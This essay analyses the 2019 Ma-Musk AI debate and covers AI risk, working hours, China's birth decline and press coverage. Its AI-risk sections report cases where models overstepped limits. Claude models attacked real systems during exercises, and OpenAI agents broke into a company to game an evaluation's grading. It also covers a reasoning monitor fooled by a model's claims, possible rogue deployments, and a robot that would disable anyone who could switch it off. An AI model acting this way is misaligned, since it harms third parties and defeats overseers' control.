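Learning from a mistake doesn't help if the mistake is irreversible. If a machine gained control of whatever people needed to stop it, they could not try again with a better design. Musk had used this kind of reasoning to argue for settling Mars, but he never applied it to AI, where it would have been his best answer to Ma.

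People who distinguish between reversible and irreversible mistakes still disagree about which kind AI will bring. Optimists expect small failures to come first and give developers time to learn. They add that delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients die while waiting for treatments that AI might have found. Pessimists doubt that developers will learn the right lesson from small failures, since a system too weak to resist correction may behave quite differently from one that is strong enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models, separately examines reversible and irreversible threats from their use inside the company and concludes that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in both cases.

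### When models entered real systems

In 2019 no AI system could carry out a long plan in the real world, so both men had very little evidence to use. Some was available by September 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model was told to attack a practice target. The model was also told that it had no internet connection, but because of a configuration error it did. In each run, the model worked for 10 to 34 hours.

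Anthropic's first explanation, in July, would have suited Ma. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models had attacked real systems because they thought these were part of the exercise. It also wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, but later walked the letter back, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By September Anthropic had decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, which it now thought was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on.

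To test this, its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the most worrying case and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

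These results count against Ma. People had set the goal, as he said they always would, but they did not control what the models did to reach it. They also did not correct the mistake quickly. One incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

The assessment also offers little support for the idea that machines will plot against their makers. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. One model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, but it carried on in most reruns. The models behaved much more like the boat in the lagoon than like Bostrom's planner, which gathers power for its own ends.

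A faulty setup does not explain every case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In another case, hundreds of OpenAI agents pursued a score, as the boat did. They broke into another company's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

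In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Anthropic models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was a simulation, so the result is a poor guide to how they would behave in a real one. Anthropic also tested new monitoring software on the incidents. The part that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

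### A low risk, for now

Outside reviewers have not clearly sided with either man. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, which means models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

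The review was light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Still, the reviewers' reason for calling the risk low matters more than the rating. They based it on the AI's limited abilities, which doesn't show whether safeguards would contain a more capable system. If Musk was right that machines will keep improving, that reason will eventually stop applying.

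METR had much better access for a second review in November, which dealt with the danger that AI might speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might well have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then.

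Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR found that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. This bears on the reply that capability brings neither motive nor power, because METR thought both might already be present in small amounts.

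### AI as normal technology

Others have since argued Ma's side better than he did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which nobody treats as a separate species. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor a scientific breakthrough.

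Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the delay between inventing a technology and relying on it. A new method has to become a product, and then firms have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to do this with electricity. Hospitals and power companies move slowly because their mistakes can do serious harm. Before anyone trusts a system with an important decision, it will normally have to work well on less important ones, so any tendency to misinterpret instructions should show up early. People can also limit a system's access, audit what it does and build in ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into helping society absorb and recover from failures than into keeping powerful AI out of people's hands.

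Like Ma, Narayanan and Kapoor have faith that people can correct mistakes, but they include the institutions that he left out. They are also much less relaxed than Ma, because they want people to work at staying in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

They returned to the subject after the incidents of 2026, in a long essay in which they looked for a middle ground between the computer security and AI safety communities. Other writers objected to how people described the incidents. Moody called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, agreed about the word but said AI systems still pose risks.

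The incidents partly fit the normal-technology view. The failures came to light while the damage was still limited, and Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented its four incidents. It has since tightened its test environments and monitoring, much as aircraft makers did after the Comet. But the view also assumes that organisations extend a system's access only after it has proved reliable, and here two leading AI companies let agents run for hours with weak barriers and poor supervision. Slow adoption by hospitals does not prevent failures inside the companies that build the models, because those companies use the newest models first. Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's count that Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks.

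### What would change minds

If Bostrom's argument is right, models should misbehave more seriously as they become more capable, and should start to hide from their operators or resist them. If AI is instead a normal technology, serious failures should become rarer as developers learn from them, as happened in aviation.

People who agree with Ma should reconsider if a model in ordinary use concealed its actions, kept pursuing a goal after its task had ended, or worked around a clear order to stop. Ma called control by machines impossible, so even one well-documented case would be strong evidence against him. People who fear AI should worry less if more capable models behaved better in settings they could not tell apart from real work. They should worry even less if outside reviewers with full access judged that the risk would stay low even for a model capable of causing a catastrophe, a standard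 that METR's October review fell well short of.

Such findings will be hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made the models trustworthy or only taught them to behave well when tested.

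AI companies have begun to act before the question is settled. Cotra reports that after the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and error.

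## Jobs, working hours and falling birth rates

Ma was as calm about jobs as about the other dangers of AI. He raised the subject soon after the exchange about Mars by asking what new jobs AI would create. He said people had worried for 200 years that new technology would take all the jobs, but it had created many instead. Electricity had given people free evenings for karaoke and dancing, he said, and AI would give them still more time. In Boreham and Ding's transcript he says that "people should work three days a week, four hours a day". He also measured progress by travel. His grandfather had visited three cities, his father 30 and he himself about 300, so he thought his grandchildren would probably visit 3,000.

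Ma's history is broadly right. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms. In rich countries only a few per cent do now, and most of the others have found different work. Machines took over some tasks, but people remained better at others, and as people grew richer they paid for new kinds of goods and services. But the economist Wassily Leontief pointed out that horses did not move into new work when machines replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and roughly 3 million by 1960, because engines could by then do nearly everything a working horse did. Ma's precedent holds only while people can do some paid work better or more cheaply than machines, and Musk expected that to end.

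### Who would pay for 12 hours?

Ma said both that "we're gonna have enough jobs" and that "we don't need a lot of jobs". Both claims can be true only if people share the work. Suppose a firm employs ten people for 48 hours a week, and AI then cuts the work it needs from 480 hours to 120. The firm could keep all ten for 12 hours each, as Ma hoped, or keep two or three full-time and dismiss the rest. Most employers would dismiss people, because every extra employee costs money to recruit, train and manage. Governments or unions could push employers to share the work instead, but Ma did not mention either.

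He also did not say who would pay people for 12 hours. Employees of Chinese enterprises worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in October 2026, according to the financial news service Cailian Press. To earn the same in 12 hours, they would need about four times the hourly pay. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *National Economy Pushed Forward with Innovation-led and High-quality Development* (2026) reports that real income per person in China grew by 5% in 2025. If hourly pay grew at that rate, it would quadruple in about 28 years (ln 4 / ln 1.05). At 2% a year, which is closer to the pace of rich countries, it would take 70 years. Workers would also have to take the whole gain as free time and spend none of it on better housing or health care.

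The calculation assumes that pay rises as fast as output, and in the United States it has not. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI cannot be the whole cause, since the share was shrinking long before useful AI was available to companies. But if the trend continues, more of the income from AI will go to the people who own the machines, and people who live on wages will not be able to afford a 12-hour week.

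John Maynard Keynes had made a similar forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, and thought that a 15-hour week would then be enough. American output per person is now roughly seven times what it was in 1930, which is within his range, but the average American private-sector employee still works about 34 hours a week. People used most of the gain to buy more, and many of the things they want, such as a house in a good district, cost more as everyone gets richer. So Ma could be right about how much AI will produce and still be wrong about the 12-hour week.

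Ma gave no clear date for the 12-hour work week. GeekWire reported that he expected it within 20 or 30 years, but in the transcript he was saying when people would start living to 100 or 120. He also said governments should reform their schools in the next 10 or 20 years so that children could find jobs and live on 12 hours of work a week. He was probably thinking of the working lives of people who were at school in 2019.

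### The 996 affair

Ma's proposal of a 12-hour week was strange because he had defended 12-hour workdays four months earlier. In April 2019 he told an internal Alibaba meeting that being able to work 996 (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) was "a huge bliss", and that people who were not prepared for such hours should not bother joining. Alibaba posted the remarks on its official account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. *China's Workers Are Protesting Tech's Deadly '996' Overtime Culture* (Chen, 2019) quotes a commenter who replied that bosses work 996 for themselves and get richer, while their staff work it without overtime pay.

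Chinese programmers were already protesting against 996 when Ma spoke about it. In March, they had started a project called 996.ICU on GitHub, a site where people share code. The name meant that anyone who works 996 risks ending up in intensive care. The programmers asked workers to report companies that demanded unpaid overtime, and the project's list included Alibaba and Ant Financial. By mid-April, more than 211,000 users had starred the page, making it the most popular on the site.

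Ma then published a long post calling it "inhumane" to force anyone to work such hours. But he still praised those who kept to 996, saying they had found a passion "beyond monetary gains" (Chen, 2019, *Alibaba’s Jack Ma Again Endorses China’s ‘996’ Overtime Culture*). Richard Liu, who ran Alibaba's rival JD.com, similarly said he would never force 996 on his staff, but that people who slacked off were not his "brothers".

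When Ma proposed a 12-hour week in August, *Jack Ma Says 12-Hour Work Week Could Be the Norm* (Chen, 2019) compared the idea with his earlier praise of 996, and Chinese internet users mocked him for it. Ma could have replied that he meant hard work now and leisure later, once machines can do the work. That reply would not explain how one would lead to the other. Alibaba's programmers already had far better tools than programmers of the 1990s, and the company had used the time saved to build more because its competitors were doing the same. Better AI tools would not by themselves change that. Electric light, Ma's own example, let people do more with their evenings, but it also made it easier to keep an office open until 9 p.m.

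Chinese courts have since rejected 996. In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published ten model cases on overtime as guidance for lower courts and arbitrators. In one, a courier company had dismissed an employee named Zhang for refusing to work 996, and arbitrators ordered it to pay Zhang 8,000 yuan. In another, an employee had signed away the right to overtime pay, and arbitrators treated the agreement as void. The second case matters more for Ma's defence, because it means a worker's consent, or passion, does not excuse an employer from paying overtime.

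The law was not new. It limits the normal working week to 44 hours and overtime to 36 hours a month. Someone who works 996 with two hours off each day for meals still works 60 hours a week, and would reach the monthly overtime limit in the third week.

China's average working week has hardly changed. CEIC's *China Average Working Hours per Week* gives a median of 46.9 hours for the months from June 2017 to June 2024, with a low of 40.2 in February 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the country, and a high of 49 in January 2024. In October 2026 the average was 48.3 hours, above that median. The figures cover all kinds of enterprises, so they don't show how many technology workers still work 996 hours, but they don't suggest that AI has begun to shorten the week.

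### The last job

Musk answered Ma's long speech about work in a few sentences. He said that AI would make jobs "kind of pointless", that the last job left would probably be writing AI software, and that eventually "the AI will just write its own software". He did not say when this would happen or what people would live on.

Musk seems to have been wrong about the order in which AI would take over jobs. Programming was one of the first professional skills in which AI became really useful, well before plumbing or nursing. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, while people still did the plumbing. One would expect this from Ashby's reasoning about learning machines, since a computer can immediately test whether code works.

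Musk may have meant the whole job of developing AI, which includes deciding what to build and judging whether it is good. People still do much of that work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Claude leads only 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to the count that Mowshowitz reproduces.

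In the 88% figure, spending two days on a change and spending two minutes approving it both count as human involvement. If engineers can now steer ten times as many changes as before, a company will need far fewer engineers unless it wants far more software. Musk's forecast could therefore come true for most programmers even if nearly every change still involved a person.

Students appear to expect AI to take computing jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. These figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, as reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026).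 They reflect students' beliefs about the job market, which may be wrong. Stricter visa rules could also explain part of the drop in graduate programmes, which rely heavily on foreign students.

Jobs in general have not become pointless, at least in China. Urban unemployment was 5.1% in October 2026 and averaged 5.2% over the first ten months of the year, the same as in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). Among people aged 30 to 59 it was 3.9%. This supports Ma's prediction that there would be enough jobs, but fits badly with his 2017 forecast of decades of pain. However, the usual international definition of employment includes anyone who works for even one hour in the survey week, so the unemployment rate would not include a person who wanted full-time work but could find only 12 hours.

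"Pointless" can also mean that work no longer gives people any satisfaction, and Musk's forecast looks weaker in that sense. People still enjoy chess, but hardly any of them earn a living from it, so chess is better evidence for Ma's view of leisure than for his view of jobs.

### What children should learn

Both men gave advice on education, and Ma spent longer on it than on almost anything else. He said schools still teach the skills the industrial age needed, mainly remembering and calculating, and that machines now do both better than people. He wanted schools to spend more time on painting, singing and dancing. His own list of questions included one about advice for young people who wanted a career in AI, and he answered that he did not think there would be any AI professionals in future.

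Musk recommended engineering, physics, art, and work in which people want to deal with other people. He wanted students to judge a subject by whether it made them "less wrong" about the future or helped them create that future. He disliked schools' teaching methods more than the subjects they taught, and said lectures were "the worst" because they convey information so slowly.

Ma's and Musk's advice overlaps more than their tone suggests, since both included art and neither wanted children to memorise facts. Each man's advice also fits poorly with his own forecasts. If AI is going to write its own software and make jobs pointless, as Musk predicted, an engineering degree is useful only until then. Ma recommended the arts partly so that children would find jobs, but machines can already write poems and paint pictures that many people like. His curriculum makes better sense as preparation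 for leisure. Someone who works 12 hours a week has a lot of free time, and will probably be happier if they can sing. Keynes had the same worry about leisure in 1930, when he wrote that people had been trained for too long to strive and not to enjoy.

Musk's test has the advantage of not requiring anyone to guess which subjects will stay useful. A student who makes predictions and checks them will notice when a skill is losing its value. But the test gives little guidance on what a seven-year-old should do in school each day, while Ma, a former teacher, offered an answer to that question.

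Ma was less consistent about work that depends on human contact. He said future jobs would be about making people happier, but he also said that in an ageing society nobody would want to look after the old, so AI would have to do it. Musk, not Ma, said that people fundamentally enjoy dealing with other people.

### Population collapse

Ma's remarks about old age led to the one subject on which the two men strongly agreed. Musk said that, assuming AI turned out well, population collapse would be the world's biggest problem in 20 years. Ma agreed, and expected big trouble for China within the same period.

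Quartz also reports that Ma was worried about China's yearly births, which he put at 18 million. The figure is garbled in the SHINE transcript. His number was out of date and too high, since China had 17.86 million births in 2016 and only 15.23 million in 2018, according to Leng in the South China Morning Post.

Births have nearly halved since then. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives the yearly totals from 2021 onwards, and DW's *China's population grows at slowest rate in decades* (2021) gives 12 million for 2020. The population first fell in 2022, by 850,000, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* for that year. Quartz had reported in 2019 that a leading Chinese think tank expected the decline to start in about eight years, but it started after three.

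| Year | Births (millions) | Population at year end (millions) | Change over the year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15.23 | 1,395.38 | +5.30 |
| 2019 | 14.65 | 1,400.05 | +4.67 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 1,412.12 | not comparable |
| 2021 | 10.62 | 1,412.60 | +0.48 |
| 2022 | 9.56 | 1,411.75 | −0.85 |
| 2023 | 9.02 | 1,409.67 | −2.08 |
| 2024 | 9.54 | 1,408.28 | −1.39 |
| 2025 | 7.92 | 1,404.89 | −3.39 |

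The 2020 jump in population is mostly a correction, because that year's census found more people than the bureau had estimated. The small rise in births in 2024 came in the Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky, and it did not last. Only 4.65 million couples married in the first nine months of 2026, the fewest for that period in 18 years, according to Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026). Few Chinese couples have children before they marry, so births will probably fall again.

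China's population decline is speeding up but is still slow. The country lost 0.24% of its people in 2025 and has lost about 0.5% since 2021. That is too slow to call a "collapse", though the word is a better fit for the shrinking of the youngest generation. Musk said that counting last year's babies shows what the world will look like in 20 years, because people take 20 years to "boot". By that method, China will have up to 17.86 million people turning 20 in 2036 and fewer than 8 million in 2045, a fall of more than half in nine years. Employers, universities and the army will notice this fall long before the total population looks very different.

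The total falls slowly at first because the large generations born before the 1990s are still alive. Later decline depends on the fertility rate. Caixin's *China’s Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026) reports the demographer Huang Wenzheng's estimate of about 0.96 children per woman, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. If the rate stayed at 0.96, each generation would be a little under half the size of the one before, and the grandchildren's generation would be about a fifth the size of the grandparents'. That would deserve to be called a collapse, but it would take most of a century, and nobody knows whether the rate will stay so low.

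Ford (2026), in *China*, cites a United Nations projection that China could have as few as 800 million people by 2100. The UN's 2024 middle scenario was lower, at about 633 million, less than half of today's population. The UN expected China to lose 204 million people, or about one in seven, between 2024 and 2054.

Musk, however, was talking about the world. In 2024 the UN projected that the world's population would grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to fall. The usual forecast in 2019 was nearly 11 billion by 2100, so forecasts have moved closer to Musk's view, but the world will almost certainly have more people in 2039 than it had when he spoke. He was right that immigration cannot solve a worldwide shortage of births, but for the next few decades some countries will still be growing, and people will be able to emigrate from them.

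Neither man connected low birth rates with working hours, though Ma had good reason to. Quartz notes that he had encouraged his employees to have more sex and more children soon after defending 996. People who get home after 9 p.m. six days a week have little time to raise a child. On stage, Ma said birth rates fall because people want fewer children as their lives get better. That is true of most countries that have grown rich, but it does not explain why China's births fell so much further in only seven years.

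Musk's forecasts about jobs and population are also in tension, because a shortage of workers can hardly be the world's biggest problem if AI makes jobs pointless. He could still regret the loss of people for its own sake, because he wanted to spread consciousness to other planets. Ma had a more practical reason to regret it, since he called the human brain the best resource on Earth, ahead of coal and oil. The economist Charles Jones has similarly argued that a shrinking population will produce fewer new ideas, and that living standards could then stop rising. AI that does original research would weaken that argument.

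Automation would not solve the pension problem. At the end of 2025 China had 323 million people aged 60 or over and 851 million aged 16 to 59, or about 2.6 people of working age for each older person. Most state pensions depend on contributions from people in work. Robots could do the work of the missing young people, but the government would then have to collect the pension money from the robots' owners.

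## How the conversation was received and mocked

Reporters and social media users began reacting while Ma and Musk were still on stage, and many found the conversation funny. They mocked Musk mainly for how he talked and Ma mainly for proposing a 12-hour working week. An agency report that TechCentral (2019) carried the same day said the conversation "went viral on social media".

Ridicule of the conversation is easy to find. NDTV (2019), an Indian broadcaster, printed about ten tweets, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) printed nine comments that it credited to Weibo. NDTV was collecting tweets that "have Twitter laughing", so it found jokes. Posts that editors pick can show what people joked about, but not how many viewers thought the conversation was ridiculous.

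### Two monologues and two faces

Several people complained that Ma and Musk hardly talked to each other. Simon Zhang, a technology worker in the audience, told Reuters that "they were each talking about their own separate topics" (story carried by BusinessLIVE). Pandaily's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma Debate AI at World AI Conference* described "alternating monologues". The journalist Wang Feng tweeted that the event was the world's strongest reminder of why moderators exist and "why they need to be paid". The technology site Wccftech (2019) reproduced the tweet in an article that called the event 45 minutes of "stammering and pontifications".

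Some of the disappointment came from the topics the two men left out. According to BusinessLIVE, there had been much speculation that they would discuss the trade war or Ma's retirement, but they discussed neither. Another member of the audience, who gave his name as Cheney, complained that Musk had said the same things about AI "millions of times before" and that Ma "was just being Jack Ma". The South China Morning Post also found that both men mostly repeated their earlier views. Technology reporters would have noticed this more than people hearing either man for the first time.

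Reuters quoted two disappointed people from the packed hall, but Bloomberg reported that the audience was "both awestruck and dumbfounded" and that spectators left their seats to take pictures of Musk. Neither account is a good guide to what most of the audience thought, because Reuters quoted so few people and Bloomberg's reporters were describing their own impression of the crowd.

Some of the jokes were about the men's faces. They "frequently pulled pained expressions and raised eyebrows", according to the Taipei Times (2019). The humour site 9GAG posted a picture from the event and told its followers to find someone who looks at them the way Ma looks at Musk, a caption people usually put under photographs of happy couples. Two other tweets in NDTV's collection sound more fond than hostile. One called the pair a "Powerhouse Couple", and the other called them "Ironman meets One Punch Man",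 after an American and a Japanese superhero.

Musk's remarks about aliens also became a meme. He had said that he would know if anyone had found aliens, and that SpaceX had an "Area 59", eight better than Area 51, the US Air Force site featured in many UFO stories. *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Debate AI, Aliens and Mars* (Gandolfo, 2019) included a set of "Aliens" images from the talk that Gandolfo's colleague at the Shanghai magazine *That's* had put together.

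The journalist Lulu Yilun Chen contributed to three of these articles. Gandolfo's article credits some of its pictures to Chen's Twitter account. NDTV's collection includes more than one of Chen's tweets, among them a complaint that there was "absolute no dialogue here". Chen was also one of the reporters on Bloomberg's story about the audience's reaction. A reader who saw all three without noticing the overlap might think that the press and the public had reached the same verdict independently.

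### Musk's delivery

Bloomberg thought that Musk came off worse. Its reporters described him as "discombobulated at times" after a late flight across the Pacific, and called him "erratic" next to Ma, whom they found more polished and reasonable even though Ma was speaking a foreign language. Zhang also thought Musk seemed jet-lagged, and Musk had arrived in Shanghai only that morning. Sina Technology, a Chinese news site, posted on Weibo that Musk sometimes seemed lost for words and that the opening was "a bit cold", which in Chinese suggests that a conversation is falling flat.

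The Next Web was much ruder. Five days after the event, it used the word "unhinged" in its headline and summed up Musk's part as meandering talks about how Earth is doomed "in, like, millions of years or something". It complained that he gave no sign of when he was joking, but praised Ma's "perfectly-delivered" reply about caring for people on Earth.

The joke about millions of years gets Musk's argument wrong, because he wasn't worried about the distant future. He wanted to settle Mars soon, and CGTN quotes him saying it is wise to assume "the time window is short". Someone could reasonably call that alarmist.

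Bloomberg also chose a strange example of Musk's "poorly articulated tangents". Musk had asked of the pace of technological change, "Is that good or bad? I dunno." He put it clumsily, but he was admitting that he didn't know whether fast progress would turn out well, and nobody else knew either. Ma said with complete confidence that machines would never control people, and reporters found him the more grounded of the two.

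The same article changes what Musk said at the most important point in the debate. When Ma says that control by machines is impossible, Bloomberg quotes Musk as replying that the biggest mistake people make is "to assume they're smart". This looks like a version of his earlier remark about AI researchers, which GeekWire quotes. In Boreham and Ding's transcript, he answers Ma by saying that people can definitely make things smarter than themselves, and then gives a reason. The Bloomberg article replaces this argument with an insult and also describes Musk's "Bond-villain chortle".

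### Ma's 12-hour week

Ma was easier to mock because he had praised 996 in April, calling it *fubao*, a word with Buddhist overtones that means the good fortune a person earns by good deeds. Bloomberg's *Jack Ma draws controversy by lauding overtime work culture* (2019) translated it as "a huge bliss". After he proposed a three-day week in August, Phoenix printed comments from two Weibo users. One asked what had happened to the *fubao* they had been promised. The other wrote that anyone who worked four hours a day, three days a week, would spend the rest of the time drinking the north-west wind, a Chinese expression for going hungry.

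In the second joke, a Weibo user raised a serious objection, that Ma had not said who would pay people to work only 12 hours a week. Wccftech asked the same question, and criticised Musk for not raising it and simply saying that AI would make jobs pointless.

Bloomberg, Wccftech, Phoenix, ITPro, That's and GeekWire all reported Ma's prediction of a 12-hour week and mentioned 996. GeekWire credited the point to The Washington Post, which had reported that some Chinese observers found the prediction grimly ironic. Xinhua, the state news agency, and the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, also reported the prediction but did not mention 996. Two articles are too few to prove that either outlet was protecting Ma, and the South China Morning Post had covered his second statement on 996 in April, according to Mothership's *Jack Ma U-turns on 996 work culture* (2019).

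Mothership, a Singaporean news site, called that second statement a U-turn because it came three days after he had praised 996. In August Bloomberg wrote that Ma appeared "to do a 180". By then he had a reputation for changing his mind about working hours, which made it harder to treat the 12-hour week as a considered forecast and explains why people who had found him sensible about Mars might find him absurd about work. The Next Web, which favoured Ma, mentioned neither the 12-hour week nor 996.

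Some Chinese comments targeted both men's wealth. One asked how these big shots had made so much money, and another said that whatever rich people say is right. A third said that "Teacher Ma", as many Chinese people call him, had met his match in someone who could boast more and do more than him.

### The respectful accounts

Xinhua called Ma and Musk "two illustrious figures" and described their conversation as an exchange of thoughts. It quoted Ma at length on jobs and said that robots would look after old people, but it reported none of Musk's opinions, so its readers would not have known that the two men had disagreed.

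Unlike Xinhua, CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, included Musk's views. Its article sorted the conversation into disagreements and agreements, and set Ma's claim that computers can never surpass their makers against Musk's reply that people would be surpassed "in every single way, guaranteed". It ended by calling AI a "fascinating yet dangerous technology", which was closer to Musk's view than to Ma's. The article was no less polite than Xinhua's, so respect for the speakers can't explain Xinhua's omission.

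Two other polite accounts reversed Musk's meaning. Sixth Tone's *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Kick Off World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2019) reported him as saying that AI research lacked imagination and should have developed even faster. He had said, as a warning about AI, that many researchers could not imagine anything smarter than themselves. Pandaily quoted Musk as replying "Yeah definitely not" to Ma's remark that he had never heard of a computer inventing a human being, which sounds like agreement. In Boreham and Ding's transcript, Musk says "definitely not" to reject Ma's claim that people are much smarter than computers.

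Pandaily still wrote that the talk gave "some good insight" into how industry leaders were preparing for AI. *Jack Ma and Elon Musk Hold Debate in Shanghai*, from getAbstract, which sells summaries to managers, gave the video 7 out of 10 and called the men's views "honest and at times incisive". It summarised the dispute in two sentences, saying that Musk sees no limit to AI while Ma believes people have an "unassailable niche". The quality of that summary suggests that a patient viewer could follow the argument despite the delivery.

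### Who people thought had won

The few posts that picked a winner were divided. In NDTV's collection, one user wrote that Ma was smarter, while another had "much respect" for Ma but thought Musk was "at a whole different level" on this subject. A third hated to agree with Musk but thought he might be right. Someone else said both views were correct and that neither man could predict what AI would do in the next decade or two.

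One commenter in Phoenix said that Ma's views were better and smarter. Another contrasted Musk's technological wisdom with Ma's humane wisdom, and a third said that Musk was to Ma as AI is to humans. That comparison might mean that Musk was far ahead or that he sounded like a machine. It could even favour Ma, since his whole case was that machines lack a heart.

A few weeks later, well-known AI researchers argued publicly about the same subject. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for a truly intelligent autonomous system, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", meaning a question that nobody can settle. LeCun's reason for calm was better than any Ma gave, because it depended on the state of the technology in 2019 and could stop being true. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that even a robot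 whose only goal was to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off.

The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) covered this argument and described the dangers as "no longer fictional". Five weeks earlier, the same site had treated Musk's worries as a rich man's ramblings. Russell's example fits in one sentence and doesn't involve aliens, and Musk might have received better coverage if he had used a similar one.

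### The clip after ChatGPT

Footage of the debate began to circulate again in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Musk joined in, writing that Ma "makes a strong case for computers being way smarter than humans", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Jack Ma 'Makes Strong Case' For Computers Being Smarter*. Musk was joking about Ma's intelligence and did not respond to anything Ma had said.

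Musk had some reason to feel that events had supported his side. Ordinary conversation would have been a good answer to his challenge in 2019, but by 2023 millions of people were talking with ChatGPT. In the clip, Ma told an audience not to worry about a technology that many viewers had since tried. But ChatGPT still made basic mistakes, so Musk's claim that machines would surpass people at everything was still unproven.

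Musk disagreed with Ma's claim that people could never make anything smarter than themselves. Benzinga's article made their positions look reversed. In its version, Ma says that machines will be much more clever than people, and Musk "very much" disagrees.

Critics had complained about Musk's delivery in 2019, but in 2023 Benzinga reported that some also doubted his motives. He had just called for a pause in AI research while registering his own AI company, and they suspected that he wanted time to catch up. This is a more serious charge than poor delivery, although his warnings could be correct even if he stood to profit from them. Neither the suspicion nor Musk's own joke shows how ordinary viewers judged the clip in 2023.

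In June 2023 swindlers used doctored footage of the debate to advertise software called "Quantum AI". The copy that O'Rourke examined claimed the software could make $1,500 in five hours from movements in cryptocurrency prices. The scam relied on the sight of two famous rich men at a technology conference and made no use of what they had actually said about AI. The link for more information led to a page that mentioned neither Ma nor Musk.

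### What the coverage left out

Ma's line about never having seen a computer invent a human being was the most widely reported of the day. CGTN, NDTV, Wccftech, Pandaily and GeekWire all reported it in some form. None of the five mentioned Musk's argument that human beings are not the last step in evolution, which was his main reason for thinking that people could build something smarter than themselves. Ma's line is short and funny, while Musk's answer digressed into early civilisations, winter and central heating, and would have been hard to quote.

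Readers missed the arguments more because outlets left them out than because outlets made jokes. The Next Web made fun of Musk from its headline onwards, but it also quoted several long passages of his remarks on chimpanzees, aliens and Mars, so readers could judge them for themselves. Xinhua made no jokes but left out everything Musk said. GeekWire reported both the argument and the odd moments. Unusually, it also told readers that AI researchers did not expect machines to match people's general intelligence soon, which was more useful for judging Musk's forecast than any description of his manner.

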